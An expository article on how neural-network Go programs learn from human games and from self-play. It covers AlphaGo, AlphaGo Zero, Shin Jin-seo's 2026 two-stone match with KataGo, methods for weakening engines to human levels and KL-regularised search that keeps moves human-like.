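The networks played moves that looked like those of strong players. They made efficient shapes, followed standard openings and corner sequences, and could fight a ko by making a threat elsewhere and then recapturing. But they also lost large groups needlessly. Maddison and colleagues wrote that their network sometimes played as if it had misjudged which large groups were alive. Tian and Zhu saw theirs fail to give a group two eyes, the separate empty points that make it safe. It also lost capturing races, in which two groups without eyes each try to capture the other first, and occasionally lost a ladder.

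A ladder shows the difficulty most clearly. Players label the columns A to T, skipping I, and number the rows from the bottom up. White has a stone on D4, and Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3. The white stone has two liberties, D5 and E4.

1. Black plays D5, which leaves White only E4.
2. White extends to E4. The two white stones now have two liberties, F4 and E5.
3. Black plays F4, which leaves only E5.
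4. White extends to E5 and again has two liberties, E6 and F5.
5. Black plays E6, White extends to F5, Black plays G5, and so on diagonally across the board.

If the way is clear, White runs into the upper right corner and loses 30 stones, worth about 60 points. But if White already has a stone on Q16, the running stones connect to it at Q15 and have three liberties, so Black can no longer capture them. Black's stones, strung out along both sides of the ladder, are now vulnerable because White can threaten two of them with a single move. The right move at D5 therefore depends on a stone eleven rows and twelve columns away, which takes effect on the 46th move of the sequence.

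Maddison's network could in principle have connected D5 with Q16, since its reach was 14 lines. But it would have had to learn that this stone matters and that most others at the same distance do not. Game records offer little help because good players work out a ladder in their heads and don't start it if it fails, and if it works, the other player usually doesn't run. In December 2014 a player on the Life in 19x19 forum, in the thread *Teaching a convolutional deep network to play go* (2014), pointed out that since professionals rarely start a ladder that fails, a network trained on their games may well learn that any ladder an opponent starts will work. Tian and Zhu also blamed the rarity of ladders in real games.

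Developers mostly dealt with ladders by calculating them separately. Maddison's network received the answer as an input plane, and Cazenave's had eight planes about ladders. Tian and Zhu added a small search for ladders, so their program did not play entirely by prediction. Barratt and Pan tried to avoid these calculations by adding diagonal cross-shaped filters long enough to cover the whole board, but they did not compare the network with one that lacked the filters.

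No equally simple calculation exists for life and death or for capturing races. The player whose group has more liberties usually wins a race, so the exact count matters. The highest category on the liberty planes was "three or more" in Clark and Storkey's and Tian and Zhu's networks, and "four or more" in Maddison's. Those planes were therefore the same for a group with five liberties as for one with nine, and the network had to infer the difference from the stones. This probably contributed to the lost races, though nobody tested it. Tian and Zhu suggested extra training on life-and-death problems. A member of the Life in 19x19 forum had already proposed this in *Teaching a convolutional deep network to play go*, with the rest of the board filled in so that nothing else mattered.

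Search addressed this weakness. With 100,000 playouts per move, Maddison's network beat the same network without search in 87% of games. Later networks passed 4 or 5 dan without search. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go*, Cazenave (2021) trained networks on games that KataGo had played against itself, and they reached a high amateur dan level using the policy alone. These networks also had a more efficient design and ladder inputs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training games alone. They also learned to predict KataGo's moves instead of human ones.

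## Training to match and training to win, 2016 to 2017

The networks that reached dan ranks on KGS learned only from human moves, without using game results. In January 2016 Google DeepMind published AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). DeepMind trained a network of the same kind on human moves, then trained a copy of it to win. The two networks have the same structure, and the copy started with the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the second round of training.

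### Two update rules

In imitation training, each recorded move a in a position s changes the weights θ of the policy p:

change in θ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂θ

The right-hand side is the direction that raises the probability of a fastest, so many such steps reduce the loss L.

Reinforcement training needs no game records. The policy plays a complete game, drawing each move at random from its own probabilities, and the rules decide who won. For every move in that game the change is

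change in θ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂θ

where z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A move becomes likelier after a win and less likely after a loss. The formulas differ only by the factor z, but the moves also come from different places: in the first rule a person chose a, and in the second the policy did.

A single game gives a noisy training signal, because it makes all the winner's moves more likely, including the mistakes, and all the loser's moves less likely, including the good ones. Over many games these errors even out, because a good move turns up in more wins than losses. Silver and colleagues later reduced the noise by subtracting from z the result they expected from that position, which helped a little. Winning an already won game then hardly changed the policy.

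### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has three sensible moves, with these invented figures:

| Move | Share of people who choose it | Chance of winning after it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 80% |

If the scores that go into the softmax can change freely, an imitation step changes the score of a move, on average, in proportion to

(share of people who choose it) − (the policy's probability for it).

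Training stops changing the policy once it gives the moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The imitator's top move is A, regardless of each move's chance of winning.

Now take a copy of that policy and train it to win. A move that wins with probability w has an average result of 2w − 1, which is 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. The policy as a whole averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21. The average change in a move's score is proportional to its probability times the amount by which it beats that average:

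- A: 0.6 × (0 − 0.21) = −0.126
- B: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.21) = +0.087
- C: 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.21) = +0.039

B gains more probability than C at first, although C is the better move, because the policy plays B three times as often. Once A's probability is close to zero, the policy's average result rises above 0.5. B is then worse than average and starts to lose probability to C. The process ends only when C has all the probability, so the maximiser's top move is C.

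| How the program chooses | Matches the human move | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, the imitator's top move | 60% | 50% |
| At random, in the human proportions | 46% | 60.5% |
| Always B | 30% | 75% |
| Always C, the maximiser's top move | 10% | 80% |

In this example, the predictor that matches human moves most often is also the weakest player. B's winning chance is only five percentage points lower than C's, and B matches three times as many people. Later programs that combine matching and winning can find moves like B. In real positions, the two goals usually conflict less, because the move most popular among strong players tends to be good. This is why imitation networks can play at dan level.

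A move's winning chance also depends on who plays the rest of the game. A player who finds C but doesn't know how to follow it up may win less often than with B. Self-play training measures the winning chances of the program that is learning, which can be very different from those of a 1 dan player in the same position.

### Why a maximiser gives up points when ahead

Since z is +1 for every win, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose Black leads by 15 points near the end of a game. One move keeps the whole lead but allows a fight that would lose Black the game one time in twenty. Another gives White seven points but guarantees the win. A program that maximises win probability plays the second move, even though the first keeps more points on average.

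When every reasonable move wins, z is the same for all of them, and the program may give up points without gaining any safety. A loss by one point also counts the same as a loss by fifty, so the side that is behind does better to gamble wildly than to accept a narrow loss. People also play safe when they are ahead, but they seldom give up points for nothing. Once a game is decided, a maximiser's choice is therefore a poor guide to the move a person would play. This is a good reason to compare the two only in undecided positions, as Razlighi and colleagues did.

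### AlphaGo's imitation network

Silver and colleagues probably trained their imitation network on the same KGS games as Maddison's group, since the totals are identical. They described the players as 6 to 9 dan, although Maddison's group described a wider range. More than a third of the games were handicap games. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

The network had 13 layers and predicted up to 57.0% of moves in test positions. The version that played in AlphaGo's matches was smaller and reached 55.4%. The table below shows each network's results against that match version, first without search and then as part of AlphaGo with search.

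| Network | Matching accuracy | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters per layer | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, averaged over eight rotations and reflections | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Increasing the number of filters from 192 to 256 raised accuracy by half a point, and the larger network won two games out of three. Averaging predictions over all eight board orientations added another 1.1 points of accuracy but hardly any wins, so how much a gain in accuracy improves play depends on how it was achieved. The averaged network was useless inside the search because it was so slow that AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions.

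AlphaGo's developers also calculated Elo ratings from a tournament between programs. On their scale, a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games and corresponds to about one dan rank on KGS. The match version of the imitation network, playing without search, was rated 1,517, compared with 431 for GNU Go, 1,298 for Pachi and 1,888 for the commercial program Zen. Pachi held 2 dan on KGS, which puts the imitation network at roughly 3 dan, the same rank darkfores2 reached in games against people.

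### The reinforced copy

The copy then played 1.28 million games in one day, again on 50 processors. In each game it played an earlier version of itself, picked at random from a growing pool. If it had always played its latest version, it might have learned tricks that worked only against that opponent.

After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network when neither used search. By the conversion above, a day of playing to win raised its strength by a little over one dan rank.

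The network trained by reinforcement learning also won 85% of games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% won by Maddison's imitation network, but that comparison overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because Darkfores2 had already won 72.6% after learning only from human games.

### Why the search kept the imitation network

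AlphaGo nevertheless used the weaker network to guide its search. Silver and colleagues found that the search played better that way, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement training concentrates on a single best one.

The search formula shows how this could happen, because the search takes a long time to first visit a move with a tiny probability. The three-move position can serve as an example again, with the constant c set to 1 and an unvisited move counted as an even game. With the human proportions, C has a probability of 10%, and the search first visits it after about 30 visits to the other moves. If reinforcement training stops halfway, when the policy gives B 98% and A and C 1% each, the policy alone wins about 75% of the time, far more than the imitator. But the search then needs about 2,700 visits before it tries C and can find that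 C is better.

A player without search needs its first choice to be good, while a search can correct a poor first choice as long as the best move is among the candidate moves.

AlphaGo took its candidate moves from a network trained to imitate people, but it learned to judge positions from self-play. Its value network, which estimates who will win from a position, worked better in the search when trained on the reinforced network's games than on the imitation network's. Silver and colleagues had first tried training the value network on the KGS games and their results. Because all the positions in a game share one result, the network memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

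The complete program, running on a single machine, was rated 2,890. A larger version beat Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games without a handicap in October 2015.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that outputs a policy p and a value v. The value, between −1 and +1, is the result the network predicts for the player to move. The weights start random, and training repeats the following steps.

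1. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 visits, with p suggesting moves and v judging the positions it reaches.
2. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move from π, and after that it plays the most visited one.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, +1 or −1, for each player.
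4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z in positions from recent games.
5. The updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of new games.

Step 4 minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third keeps the weights from growing large, and its c is a small constant unrelated to the c in the search formula.

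The second term is the imitation loss, with the search's move probabilities π in place of the human's move. If π gives a probability of 1 to the move a person played, the term becomes −log p(a), as in training on game records. The policy in AlphaGo Zero still learns by imitation, but its target is the search, which plays somewhat better than the policy alone because it looks ahead.

In the three-move position, one round of search and training can remove almost all of the human preference for A. Suppose the policy starts by giving A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the search makes 1,600 visits with its constant set to 1, and every evaluation exactly matches the stated winning chances. A then gets about 2% of the visits, B about 7% and C about 90%. After training, the policy gives the moves roughly these probabilities, and the next search starts from them.

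Copying the visit shares also narrows the policy less abruptly than the win-or-loss rule could, because B keeps some probability while the search still visits it. AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search could still visit a move to which the policy gave very little probability.

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* applied the same loop to other games. Because chess can end in a draw, it scored results as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

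### A human-trained network beside a self-play one

To find out what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same structure on KGS games. They used the same formula, with the human's move as π and the game's result as z. They then tested both kinds of network on professional games from GoKifu, an online collection that neither had trained on.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting results |
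|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better than the self-play networks at predicting what professionals would play, but worse at predicting who would win. Always answering "50%" would give an error of 0.25 on the scale used for predicting the winner. The paper's main text reverses the result about winners, but the figures in its table are clear.

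Both networks played using tree search, with about 0.4 seconds per move. The human-trained player was stronger at first, when the self-play network still moved at random, but the self-play player overtook it within 24 hours. After three days, the self-play player won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The network that predicted human moves better played much worse, even though both networks had the same structure. This is the same contrast as between A and C, but over whole games. The experiment leaves several questions open.

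The gap in prediction would probably have been wider if the human-trained network had learned from professional games. It learned from amateur games and scored 60.4% on KGS games, about six points more than on the professional games in the GoKifu test.

Five points is a small gap for two programs with such different goals. Matching accuracy includes the many forced or obvious moves that any competent player finds, whether or not it has seen a human game. The 49% is also well above the rates at which people matched KataGo's choices, but those rates are not directly comparable, because Carlson ranked moves by score margin, and Razlighi and colleagues covered only undecided middle games.

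The gap doesn't simply grow with strength, since the 40-block network was much stronger than the 20-block one and predicted professionals' moves slightly better. It was also larger and trained for longer, and either could be the reason. Perhaps professionals and very strong programs agree on more of the difficult moves, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

The difference in playing strength comes from both the policy and the value estimates, because the search relies on both. Silver and colleagues gave the results of the human games only a hundredth of the normal weight in training, to stop the network from memorising them again. The human-trained player therefore evaluated positions less accurately and also drew its moves from a different policy, and the match between the two players can't separate these effects.

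Ratings without search give a better idea of the policies themselves. The 40-block network, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. That is above Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 when the 2016 paper was submitted, and about 1,500 points above AlphaGo's imitation network without search. The self-play network was also several times deeper, but depth can't easily explain so large a difference, since Cazenave's 28-layer network trained on professional games reached only 4 dan on KGS. With search, the 40-block program was rated 5,185.

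A program that starts from human games can still surpass human level if it then trains to win. AlphaGo Master began with imitation training, then trained with the same self-play loop. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games around the beginning of 2017. The 40-block AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-chosen inputs and random playouts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

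Games from different stages of AlphaGo Zero's training show its choices moving towards human ones and then away. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a beginner. In the following days it discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and for a while it played some of them often. It later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things a human player learns. A program trained to win can therefore adopt a human corner sequence and later drop it, whereas one trained to imitate keeps playing it for as long as the players in its records do.

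### Two stones against KataGo, July 2026

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, giving neither player a handicap. By 2026 an even match would have had little point. When Shin Jin-seo played KataGo that July, the organisers gave him two stones in all three games, as the Korean news outlet 이데일리 announced in *'인간 최강' 신진서 9단, 2점 깔고 바둑 AI와 대결…과연 이길까?* (2026).

| Game | Handicap | Result | Moves |
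|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | two stones to Shin | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | two stones to Shin | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | two stones to Shin | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The headline of 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) gives the handicap in the first game, and 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) gives the number of moves. 천 gives both for the second game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) confirms that the deciding game also had a two-stone handicap, and 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) gives its length.

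Many headlines about the series left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 이데일리's *신진서, 최강 AI 카타고 꺾었다…1패 뒤 2연승 ‘인간의 역전승’* (2026), which reports that Shin beat the strongest AI with two wins in a row after a loss. A reader who saw only these would think a person had overtaken the programs in even games.

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

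Shin won by protecting the lead that the stones provided, which 羊城晚报 puts at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated corner sequence that used up a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin had lost about 12 points of the lead by the end of that game. In the third, Shin avoided fights and built territory, and lost seven points of a starting lead that 观察者网 puts at 18.5. These losses don't measure the difference in skill exactly. Like any player maximising the chance of winning, Shin had reason to trade points for safety, while KataGo could improve its chance of winning with risky moves that would lose points if they failed.

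Two wins and a loss suggest that the best human player and KataGo are roughly even at two stones under these time limits, though three games are too few to be sure. 观察者网, citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, reports that KataGo had won its earlier two-stone games against professionals overwhelmingly. It also says that few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win the match.

观察者网 reports that Shin's win probability was 99% at the start of the third game, although Shin had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap. Such an estimate presumably comes from a program trained on self-play, and describes what would happen if two players of the program's strength continued from that position.

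## Weakened engines and search kept close to human moves, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 anyone could download a Go program much stronger than the best professionals. Two open-source programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had reproduced AlphaGo Zero's training method, and KataGo followed soon after. These programs were poor opponents for most people. *Position Control and Production of Various Strategies for Game of Go* (Shi, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that an intermediate player can't beat them even with nine handicap stones.

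Strong Go engines' moves were hard to learn from because they often differed from anything a person would consider. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested three KataGo networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, on professional games. The networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the moves. Players wanted opponents and game reviews they could understand, which gave researchers a new reason to predict human moves. The first attempts weakened a strong engine without using human games.

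### Less search is not enough

The simplest way to weaken an engine is to give it fewer visits. *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this works badly because the program needs search to handle tactics such as ladders, so its strength collapses below a certain number of visits. The weakened engine plays very well for most of the game and then makes a beginner's mistake.

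Reducing search also doesn't weaken the program enough. KataGo's policy with no search plays at around 4 dan on the Online Go Server (OGS), so a 10 kyu player would still lose nearly every game. Training a separate network for each level would avoid both problems, but Wu and colleagues thought it would take too much time and testing in a game whose players range from 30 kyu to professional 9 dan.

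### The strength index

Wu and colleagues instead let ELF OpenGo search normally and changed only how it picks a move afterwards. If move i received nᵢ visits, the program plays it with probability

P(i) = nᵢ^z / Σ nⱼ^z.

The power z is the strength index. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trace this formula to work by Sephton and colleagues in 2015. Wu and colleagues added a threshold that removes every move with less than a tenth of the top move's visits. If the search gives four moves 200, 100, 40 and 10 visits, the threshold is 20, so the last move is removed.

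| Visits | z = 2 | z = 1 | z = 0 | z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78% | 59% | 33% | 3% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% | 33% | 13% |
| 40 | 3% | 12% | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | removed | removed | removed | removed |

With a very large z, the program plays as it normally does, and with a negative z, it favours the least visited of the moves left after the threshold is applied. Without the threshold, the move with 10 visits would have a 93% probability at z = −2. Such a move could be terrible, because the search may have tried it only for exploration.

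In matches of 250 games at one second per move, ELF OpenGo at z = 2 was about 150 Elo points below its full strength. The gap was about 640 points at z = 0 and 980 at z = −2. Strength fell roughly in a straight line over this range, which makes z easy to use as a difficulty setting. A program can also adjust z automatically, lowering it after each win and raising it after each loss. With this rule, ELF OpenGo won between 43% and 55% of its games against five copies of itself set to different strengths. Against people, z generally settled after about 20 games, according to Chen and colleagues' account of a follow-up study, *Strength Adjustment and Assessment for MCTS-Based Programs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

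The weakest setting was still far too strong for amateurs. Wu and colleagues estimated that ELF OpenGo's settings ranged in rating from about 3,300 to 4,300, while AlphaGo's developers had rated the professional Fan Hui at about 2,900. To reach beginner level, Wu and colleagues had to apply the same method to three weaker versions of another program, CGI.

The index also contains no information about people. A superhuman program seriously examined every move that passes the threshold, and z only sets how often the less promising ones are played. The search may never have visited a 5 kyu player's typical mistake, and then no value of z can produce it. Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of method for aiming at a 50% win rate without considering how people at that level behave, and they later measured a poor match with human moves.

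### KaTrain's weak players

KaTrain is a program for playing against KataGo and getting feedback on one's moves. In May 2020 its developer described several ways to weaken KataGo to kyu level (sanderl, in *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*). The weakened versions had by then played about 6,000 games on OGS in three weeks and drawn plenty of reactions from opponents.

The first method limits the program to a random selection of legal moves, for example five plus a third of the total, and plays the one that KataGo's policy rates highest. With 300 legal moves, the selection contains about 105. It omits the policy's first choice about two times in three, and all of the top three in about 28% of positions. To prevent the worst mistakes, the program always plays a move to which the policy gives a probability above 95%. Even so, sanderl found that the best move in the selection was often bad enough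 to look strange.

The local style makes the program more likely to consider points near the last move, and the tenuki style makes it more likely to consider points far from it (tenuki is Japanese for playing elsewhere). Of the styles sanderl tried, only the local one was stronger than the plain version. The tenuki style had to play normally in the endgame, because otherwise an opponent could keep putting the program's stones in atari while the program played elsewhere.

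A second method discards moves with a policy probability below 0.1%, then picks one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to a power of its policy probability. This was sanderl's favourite opponent because it had a varied style and played few crazy moves. It still blundered occasionally because it did no reading, according to KaTrain's documentation, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*.

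The third method limits how many points a move may cost. KataGo estimates the score after each candidate, and the program plays a move with a probability proportional to

e^(−points lost × strength).

At a strength of 0.5, a move that loses one point is 61% as likely as the best move, one that loses two points is 37% as likely, and one that loses ten points is less than 1% as likely. This player was extremely good at life and death but weak in the endgame, where losing one point is a large mistake.

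KaTrain later added a bot based on the blinded method, with an adjustable rank from 15 kyu to 3 dan. Its developer calibrated it against programs such as GNU Go and Pachi. In June 2020 a 9 kyu player welcomed it in *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain* as a way to play an opponent only a little stronger. Calibrating the rank sets how often the bot should win, but its moves can still be unlike those of a person at that rank.

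### What looked unnatural

Sanderl's main difficulty was that points are a poor measure of how human a mistake is. Overlooking that a corner group can die is a very human error, unlike ignoring an atari on 20 stones, although both may lose the same number of points.

Policy probabilities did not reliably indicate urgency either. If two moves both save a corner, each may get only 50%, while a routine joseki move can get over 80% even when several alternatives are fine. A rule that makes the program play any move above a set percentage can therefore make it play the joseki move and let the corner die.

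Another KaTrain bot tried to win by about two points, deliberately losing points whenever it was further ahead. A 4 to 5 kyu player lost to it by more than 35 points each time and noticed that it played strange moves once it had the lead. The player concluded that it was hard for a program to find a move "that is bad enough, and yet feels natural".

Shi and colleagues measured more systematically how often a weakened engine plays unnatural moves, using Leela Zero on a 13 by 13 board. They had it play below its full strength against Ray, a weaker program, and asked nine people ranked from 8 kyu to 8 dan to mark unnatural moves in the first 60 moves of 15 games. The reviewers did not know which version had played. A simple version that chose the move with a win probability nearest 50% made 2.29 unnatural moves per game. A more careful version made 1.22 and still lost 48% of its games to Ray.

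Much of what seemed unnatural about the program was where it played. On average, Leela Zero played 3.16 lines from Ray's last move, while Ray played 2.65 lines from Leela Zero's. In one game, Black invaded a corner at C3, and Leela Zero answered on the far side of the board at L11. The move was not bad, but a beginner would expect an answer at D3 and might feel ignored.

The careful version therefore raised the policy probabilities of nearby moves and lowered those of distant ones. When ahead, it also weighed a move's policy probability against its win probability. In one position, D3 had a win probability of 69.7% and L11 had 69.0%. If the only goal were to give up some advantage, the program would play L11, although the loss is tiny and D3 is much more natural. Subtracting a tenth of each move's policy probability from its win probability gives 65.7% for D3 and 67.6% for L11, so the program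 plays D3, which has the lower total.

Leela Zero still often rated an opening as heavily in its favour when a person would have seen an even game, and then played odd moves to give the advantage back. In another game, ELF OpenGo did not respond to a ladder that threatened three of its stones, lost them and resigned soon after. In the endgame, half a point can separate a 100% win probability from 0%, so a program that avoids large drops in win probability can't deliberately lose by a small margin, as a human teacher might. Shi and colleagues switched to KataGo's score estimates for the endgame.

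All these corrections rely on guesses about what people find natural. Shi and colleagues assumed that their network's policy probabilities would roughly reflect this, even though the network had learned without human games.

### From rating bands to a human starting point

Chess researchers instead used data to learn how humans play. Their program Maia (2020) consists of nine networks, each trained on games by players in a different rating band between 1100 and 1900, using more than 100 million games in total from the server Lichess. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that Maia predicts up to 53% of human moves, compared with about 43% for Leela, a self-play chess engine, and 38% for the engine Stockfish. Each network predicts players near its own band best. Anderson and colleagues add that each network plays above its band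 because combining many players' choices averages out their individual mistakes. Jacob and colleagues found that this holds for the weaker networks but not for the strongest, which played below the level of the people it imitated in all but the fastest games. They thought this was because stronger players plan more deeply, which a network without search can't reproduce.

Go programs trained to imitate professional games had reached only amateur dan ranks when they played without search. Jacob and colleagues, including KataGo's developer David Wu, added search to an imitation policy, with a penalty for departing from that policy.

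### The rule for balancing winning and matching

Let τ(a) be the probability that the human-trained policy gives to move a. Let u(a) be the move's utility, the expected result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The task is to choose new probabilities π(a) that make

Σ π(a) · u(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the human policy. The number λ (lambda) sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

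The solution takes three steps.

1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. The derivative, u(a) − λ · log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ, must therefore be the same for every move.
2. Rearranging gives log(π(a) / τ(a)) = u(a)/λ + a constant.
3. Raising e to the power of both sides gives

π(a) = τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ) over all legal moves, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity being maximised curves downwards everywhere, so this is the only maximum.

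In the three-move position used earlier to compare imitation with winning, the human probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the utilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.6. With λ = 0.5:

- A: 0.6 × e^0 = 0.600
- B: 0.3 × e^1 = 0.815
- C: 0.1 × e^1.2 = 0.332

Dividing by the total, 1.747, gives 34% for A, 47% for B and 19% for C. With these percentages, the quantity being maximised is 0.28. Copying the human proportions scores 0.21 because the average result is lower. Always playing C scores −0.55 because people rarely choose it.

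Other values of λ make the program play anywhere from purely imitating humans to purely trying to win. The last column shows how often the program wins if it draws its move from these probabilities.

| λ | A | B | C | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 54% | 34% | 12% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 47% | 19% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 52% | 47% | 77% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 80% |
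| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

When λ is very large, u(a)/λ is close to zero for every move, so the human probabilities barely change. As λ approaches zero, even a small difference in utility outweighs any human preference, as long as the human policy gives the better move some probability. The top move is A when λ is above 0.72, C when it is below 0.09, and B in between, although neither pure imitation nor pure maximising would put B first.

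KaTrain's point-loss formula is a special case of this rule, with points as the utility and the same human probability for every move. It therefore gives the overlooked corner and the ignored atari the same probability if both lose 20 points. If people overlook the corner 500 times as often as they ignore the atari, the new rule keeps that ratio of 500 to 1.

### The experiment on professional games

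Jacob and colleagues derived the exponential rule for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once, and KataGo later used it with its human model. For Go they ran ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. Earlier work by Grill and colleagues (2020) had shown that the visit shares in such a search come close to solving nearly the same problem, with

λ ≈ c / √(number of visits),

where c is the constant that weights the policy in the search formula.

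The tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, as the sum of τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a)). A similar derivation gives π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − u(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-move position with λ = 0.5, the probabilities are about 36%, 44% and 21%, close to those from the exponential rule. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little in practice.

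They trained a 20-block residual network on about 73,000 professional games from GoGoD, played between 1900 and 2014, and tested it on about 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. The network learned both its policy and its value estimates from these human games, so the search did not use superhuman evaluations. Each search had 50 visits, counting the starting position. At each setting, they also played 1,000 games between the network with search and the same network without it, sampling moves at temperature 1. The λ values below are calculated from the formula with 49 visits, and the likelihoods from the reported losses.

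| c | λ | Matching accuracy | Likelihood | Wins against imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | infinite | 57.8% | 0.250 | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 58.1% | 0.256 | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 58.3% | 0.257 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 58.5% | 0.256 | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 58.1% | 0.249 | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 57.1% | 0.228 | 96.4% |

The best setting raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but the standard error was about 0.1, and the network without search was already about as accurate as any earlier imitation network tested on GoGoD. The likelihood also rose, so the search improved the probabilities of human moves in general, not only the choice of top move. Jacob and colleagues calculated the likelihood with the smooth formula instead of raw visit shares, because a search of 50 visits sometimes doesn't include the move the professional played, and the likelihood would then be zero.

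The gain in strength was much larger. At c = 2, where accuracy peaked, the network with search won seven games out of eight. Part of that margin could come from the temperature, since a policy that draws its moves at random sometimes picks a poor one. But when both sides used a temperature of 0.3, which concentrates play on the likeliest moves, the network with search still won 85.3% of games. That is a little more than one dan rank by the conversion AlphaGo's developers used. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the program against people, so how close it came to professional strength is unknown.

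### Why a little search helps and a lot hurts

In the three-move position, search could only make the predictions worse, because the policy already matched the frequencies of human moves exactly. A real imitation network makes errors, some of them because people look ahead and the network doesn't.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. The first loses a group in a ladder that strong players would read out, so its utility is −0.4. The second has a utility of 0 and the third 0.05. With λ = 0.29, the exponential rule changes the probabilities to 16%, 58% and 26%. The second move, which more strong players would choose, is now the top prediction.

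With λ = 0.02, the third move gets 82% and the second 18%. The two differ by 0.05 in utility, or 2.5 percentage points of winning chance, which few people could notice during a game. The search now overrides a human preference because of a difference that did not influence the players. The estimated difference may also be wrong, since both utilities are estimates.

More visits have a similar effect if c stays the same, because λ shrinks as the number of visits grows. At c = 2, λ falls from 0.29 with 49 visits to 0.05 with 1,600, which is lower than any value in the experiment. Keeping λ at 0.29 would require raising c to about 11. The formula therefore predicts a loss of accuracy with more visits, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test this directly, since their Go experiments varied c but not the number of visits. Such a loss would fit an earlier chess study in which search with a standard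 engine's settings made Maia's predictions significantly worse.

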